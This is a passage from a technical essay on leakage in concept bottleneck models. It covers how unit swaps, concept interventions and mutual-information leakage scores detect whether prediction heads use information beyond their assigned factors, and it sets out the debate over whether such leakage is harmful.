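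A swap can also miss a real dependence. Suppose five units all encode the beak and the head follows the majority. Swapping one of them changes nothing, so the auditor should also swap groups of units, excluding the one assigned to the beak. A swap can exaggerate a dependence too. If two units nearly always rise and fall together, changing only one creates a combination that the head was not trained on, and a flexible head may respond erratically. One check is to compare each altered set of unit outputs with its nearest neighbours in the training data and see whether the effect persists among the sets that resemble those neighbours.

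If two birds both have red wings but the unit outputs 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, swapping the outputs mostly changes what the head receives about wings. The auditor can therefore report pairs where the unit is wrong about its own factor separately from pairs where it is right about both birds. Leaving out the first group would hide any leak through the unit's mistakes.

### Setting factors to their true values

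A concept intervention replaces a unit's output with the true value of its assigned factor, as when a radiologist corrects the "bone spur" unit. Researchers usually correct more and more units and plot label accuracy at each step. If the head uses the factors as intended, accuracy should rise, because each correction removes errors. A fall suggests that the head was relying on other information in the units' outputs that the corrections erased.

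Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried this with two jointly trained models on a version of dSprites with five independent factors and eight labels. The true factors fully determine the label, so the task doesn't require leakage. One model passed on probabilities and the other logits. Their accuracy on both factors and label was fairly similar, though the logit model was slightly more accurate. As the experimenters then corrected randomly chosen factors, label accuracy rose for the probability model and dropped significantly for the logit model. The logit model also had considerably higher oracle and niche impurity scores.

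The two models needed different interventions, which could explain some of the contrast. A probability can be set to 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", but a logit has no natural endpoints. The intervention on the logit model therefore used the 5th percentile of the unit's outputs for "no" and the 95th for "yes". In a leaky unit, these values also carry information about other factors. The wing unit's four logits are −4.60, −3.18, 3.18 and 4.60, so the 95th percentile is 4.60, the value for red-winged birds with black beaks. Correcting the wing factor to "yes" would also give the head the value for a black beak.

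To rule out this explanation, they trained two logit models with the same encoder design but heads of different sizes, and intervened on both in the same way. Accuracy fell for the model with the smaller head, which also had the higher impurity scores. This fits a finding by Parisini and colleagues. They gave models a linear head for tasks that no linear head can solve from the true factors, and leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons. When a head is too simple to compute the label from the factors, joint training seems to move part of the computation into the units.

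A poor response to interventions doesn't always prove leakage, although Parisini and colleagues regard it as proof, with "perfect specificity". Suppose three independent factors are each true half the time, and the label is whether at least two of them are true. The units for the second and third factors output exactly 0 or 1. The first unit outputs 0.4 for "no" and 0.6 for "yes", and the head compensates with a weight five times as large. Each unit has only two possible outputs, which match its own factor, so nothing leaks. The head is also always right.

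Setting the first unit to its true value of 0 or 1 makes its contribution to the logit five times larger. This overrides the other two units, so the head outputs the first factor and accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Setting the unit to its average output for the true value, 0.4 or 0.6, would not have changed the predictions. Units this compressed are most likely when training gives little weight to factor accuracy. Such models often leak too, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

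A good response to interventions is even weaker evidence, as Parisini and colleagues acknowledge. In a concept embedding model, an intervention only selects between the "present" and "absent" vectors, and the encoder computes both from the image. Each vector can contain much information about the label, which the head can still use after the correction. Training also includes random interventions with true values, so the encoder can learn to put more label information into whichever vector the true value will select. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage* and found it on two of their five datasets. When it occurs, an expert who sets "red wings" to "yes" improves the prediction partly because the selected vector helps to identify the species.

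### Do leakage scores predict the response?

Intervention curves don't show which units leak, and computing them for many factors is expensive. The two leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues require no intervention. For unit *i*, the *concepts-task leakage* score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Uᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

the extra information that the unit gives about the label compared with its true factor, as a share of the label's entropy. For two units, the *interconcept leakage* score is

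ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Uᵢ; Uⱼ)/√(H(Uᵢ)H(Uⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The model's overall scores are averages over units and pairs of units. Suppose the label is beak colour. The wing unit gives the full bit about it and the true wing colour gives none, so the unit's CTL is 1. If the bottleneck also has a clean hard unit for the beak, the two units share 1 bit and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so their ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The normalisation works here because the outputs are discrete. The ordinary entropy of a continuous output is infinite, and the usual substitute can be negative, so ICL values for soft units are harder to interpret.

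Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbours. Given enough data, this method can detect almost any pattern, and it doesn't correspond to any particular head. If we swap the wing unit's outputs between the two kinds of red-winged bird, both scores stay the same, although a two-class linear head can no longer extract any information about beaks. The scores therefore measure what information is present, and experiments are needed to test whether they predict a head's behaviour.

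Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with an *intervention score*. They train a fresh head on the true factors, measure its accuracy, and subtract the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the true factors. A score of zero means that the model's head does as well with true values as a head trained on them. Across dozens of models per dataset, they calculated the correlation between this score and each measure of leakage:

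| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coordinates, weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three coordinates, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent factors | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated factors | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, independent factors | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated factors | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
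| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL correlations are statistically significant on all eight datasets and the ICL correlations on five. CTL beats the oracle impurity score on all eight, but ICL is slightly behind it on three, although Parisini and colleagues write that both scores beat it everywhere. Even so, CTL's correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesions means that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score there.

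The models for each dataset differed in the weight on factor accuracy and in whether they passed on logits or probabilities. Both choices affect leakage, but they also affect how far the units' outputs are from 0 and 1, which can by itself lower accuracy under intervention. These choices may therefore explain some of the correlation. Comparing models that differ only in random seed would be a stricter test.

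The synthetic data of *Measuring What Matters* could support such a test, because a researcher can choose the rule that links factors to label. The paper applies the same policy to every design, intervening within a fixed budget on the factors most likely to change the prediction. It measures decision support as the accuracy after interventions minus the accuracy of an ordinary black-box model. This is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a concept embedding model can do well on it through leakage, so the leakage score and the accuracy gain need to be reported separately.

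### What factor-prediction tests miss

All these tests depend on a list of labelled factors, and a unit may encode something that isn't on it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave dSprites images a background colour that matched the label's class 75% of the time. A model trained on these images still predicted the factors accurately on plain test images, but it predicted the label poorly. The factors determine the label, so the head must have learned to rely on something else, probably traces of background colour in the units. The model's impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained on plain images, but the scores couldn't have shown that background colour was the cause, because it was not a labelled factor.

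A unit can also predict the right factor from the wrong part of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influence a unit and showed that an accurate unit can rely on features unrelated to its own factor. He also cites a study of locality by Raman and colleagues (2025), which found that units may depend on parts of the input outside the regions where their factors are located.

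Suppose every red-winged bird in a dataset also has a red tail, no other bird does, and the encoder uses only the tail. The "red wing" unit outputs the right answer for every bird. No probe can extract anything beyond the true factor, and hard replacement, swaps and interventions reveal no problem. But the unit will give the wrong answer for a red-winged bird with a brown tail.

By the mutual-information definition, this unit doesn't leak, so a probe that finds no leakage is correct, but it is easy to read too much into that result. To detect the problem, the auditor has to recolour the tail in the input image, leave the wings alone, and check whether the "red wing" unit changes. This is easy with synthetic robots, since a researcher can redraw one part. In real photographs, an edit may leave marks that the encoder responds to, so an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the picture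 is a useful control.

### Is leakage harmful?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage corrupts a model's explanations. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using factors such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the factors. If the "tumour grade" unit also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who inspects it can't tell what the recommendation depends on. Correcting the grade may also erase the signs of spread, which would change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

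Their experiments support the mechanism. When they removed factors that the task needed, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving factor accuracy more weight didn't generally prevent it. They also cite results for concept embedding models on CUB, where removing up to 90% of the factors left label accuracy almost unchanged, so that accuracy can hardly depend on the factors shown to the user. They conclude that if no more annotated factors are available, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model.

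Espinosa Zarlenga rejects that conclusion because incomplete factor lists are normal in practice. In his view, few people will use a model that sacrifices much accuracy, so a model needs some way to pass on information that the factors lack. He calls leakage *benign* if the part of the representation that an intervention changes contains the information about the factor, and the part left unchanged contains the information about the label that the factors lack. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that penalizes the head's errors on the label when every factor has its true value.

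His main example uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A hybrid model with 22 assigned units and 500 extra units with no assigned factors reached 73.3% label accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. The two models predicted the factors about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Interventions raised the hybrid's accuracy further, and after several of them its accuracy exceeded that of the independent model with every factor corrected.

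He also compared the five largest head weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five matched those of the independent model, while two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong indication that the hybrid uses the factors in much the same way as a model without leakage.

The overlap is evidence about how the head treats the factors, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of the other 500 units, which can outweigh the top five even though each may have a small weight. Most of the gain of nearly 26 points probably comes from those units. If so, for many birds, an explanation in terms of the 22 factors would omit what made the prediction correct.

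Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also gives only partial explanations when the factor list is incomplete. This seems to confuse explaining what makes a bird a sparrow with explaining the model's prediction. A model without leakage may do the first poorly, but its 22 scores, unlike the hybrid's, fully determine its prediction, so a user can trace it.

The example also concerns a broader kind of leakage than unit audits measure. The hybrid can carry additional information in separate units, so its assigned units might encode only their own factors. A plain bottleneck with one number per factor has no separate units, so correcting a unit overwrites everything it held, including any useful leaked information. Correcting every factor leaves the head with only the true values, and it can't do better than those allow. The defence is therefore strongest for hybrid and embedding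 models, where part of the representation survives an intervention.

Both sides agree that some leaky models respond badly to corrections. On the 22-attribute task, Espinosa Zarlenga found that a joint logit model, a large hybrid and a concept embedding model trained without random interventions barely responded to corrections. His extra loss restored the response in all three. This refutes the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions, but it doesn't make corrections safe in general. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that benign leakage alone can't guarantee a good response, because the response also depends on what the head has learned.

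He also accepts that shortcuts such as background colour are a legitimate concern, but he regards them as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them out of his defence. This distinction matters little to people using a model. If a doctor's correction fails because the units encode the hospital's scanner, the doctor has the same problem whether or not other kinds of network have this flaw.

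Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the bottleneck is for. Someone who wants accurate predictions that improve with expert input can reasonably accept a hybrid, provided that interventions work on data like those the model will be used on, but a hybrid won't do for someone who has to justify each decision from the listed factors. In either case, swapping activations in the hybrid's 22 assigned units would show how much its predictions depend on leakage in those units, rather than on the 500 units that have no claimed interpretation.
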